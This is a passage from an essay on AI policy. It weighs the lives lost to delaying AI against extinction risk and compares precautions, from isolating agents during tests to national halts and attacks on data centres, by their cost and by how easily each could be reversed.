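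The two answers differ greatly, even though the people in both cases agree about the danger and what AI can produce. Jones also finds that people should accept much more risk if AI would lengthen lives, because they would then be weighing the deaths AI might cause against the deaths it would delay. His model leaves out future generations, which makes continuing AI development look better. It also covers when to stop for good, while most current proposals are for a delay that would give researchers time to make AI safer.

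A rougher calculation works better for a delay. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, a one-year delay would result in about six million more deaths, or 0.075% of the people now alive. Counting only people now alive, the delay would be justified if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. For someone who puts that chance at 10%, cutting it by a hundredth would be more than enough. For someone who puts it at 0.1%, the delay would have to cut it by more than three-quarters. Either way, millions would die because of the delay, and whether it is justified depends on how much safer it would make AI.

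As Reason objected, a pause in one country might achieve very little. Hindustan Times' *AI wars*, an opinion column that wants the United States to press ahead, notes that American companies are already turning to Chinese models, which anyone can download, to save money and keep their data from the big American laboratories. If American rules made domestic models scarcer or more expensive, more users would switch to systems that no American regulator controls. This is a serious objection to strict rules in one country, but companies began switching without a moratorium, mostly because of price and privacy, so the column's evidence shows little about how much more switching a pause would cause.

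As evidence for the value of an American lead, the column cites Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model, which gave others time to repair the security flaws the model had exposed. This is a good argument for being ahead, and it is also an example of a successful delay. A lead gives a developer room to wait, but it makes people safer only if it is used that way.

Slowing AI could also concentrate power. The Hindustan Times column predicts that the strongest systems may be so powerful that Washington will insist on monopolising them. Expensive licences would favour companies that are already large, and a body enforcing a worldwide ban would need the power to inspect computers everywhere. Supporters of regulation can answer that an unrestrained race may leave the same power with whichever company or government wins. The danger therefore matters for deciding who should control AI and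 who should supervise those in control, but it is not by itself a reason to go faster.

### Which AI precautions are easy to undo

Most of these losses come from a few drastic measures. The table gives rough judgements of what people would give up by taking some precautions and how easily they could reverse each one.

| Precaution | Main cost | If it proves unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| Isolating AI agents better during tests | Developers' time and money | Developers can relax it at once |
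| Letting outsiders test models before release | Some delay and loss of secrecy | Easy to end, but leaked secrets stay leaked |
| Holding back one model while others repair flaws | Weeks or months of sales and use | The developer can release it |
| Preparing to monitor large data centres | Money and commercial privacy | Governments can stop, but may want to keep the power |
| A long halt in one country | AI's benefits, and perhaps a lead over rivals | Parliament can lift it, but the lead may be gone |
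| Attacking a rival's data centres | Lives, and possibly a war | Nobody can undo it |

Caution can reasonably win by default for the measures near the top of the table, because their drawbacks are small and mistakes can be corrected once somebody notices them. A sceptic who wants to block these measures should have to show that they would not work or that their drawbacks are larger than they appear. For measures further down, the burden of proof should move to the advocate. Someone who proposes a long halt needs an estimate of how much risk it would remove and a plan for what researchers would do with the time.

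An expiry date can move a measure up the table. If a halt ends after a year unless legislators renew it, its supporters have to produce new evidence to keep it. Supporters might object that companies would wait it out, and that chips would pile up during the halt, allowing a sudden jump in capability afterwards. These objections are reasons to choose the halt's length carefully and to limit chips as well as training.

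The last row applies to a real proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which works only if states are willing to attack a rival's data centres. A government would probably have to decide whether to attack with incomplete intelligence about what the rival was building and how close it was to finishing. If its leaders treated a 1% chance that the rival would develop superintelligence as a certainty, they would be applying Cheney's reasoning to a country that, unlike Iraq, might be able to retaliate with nuclear weapons.
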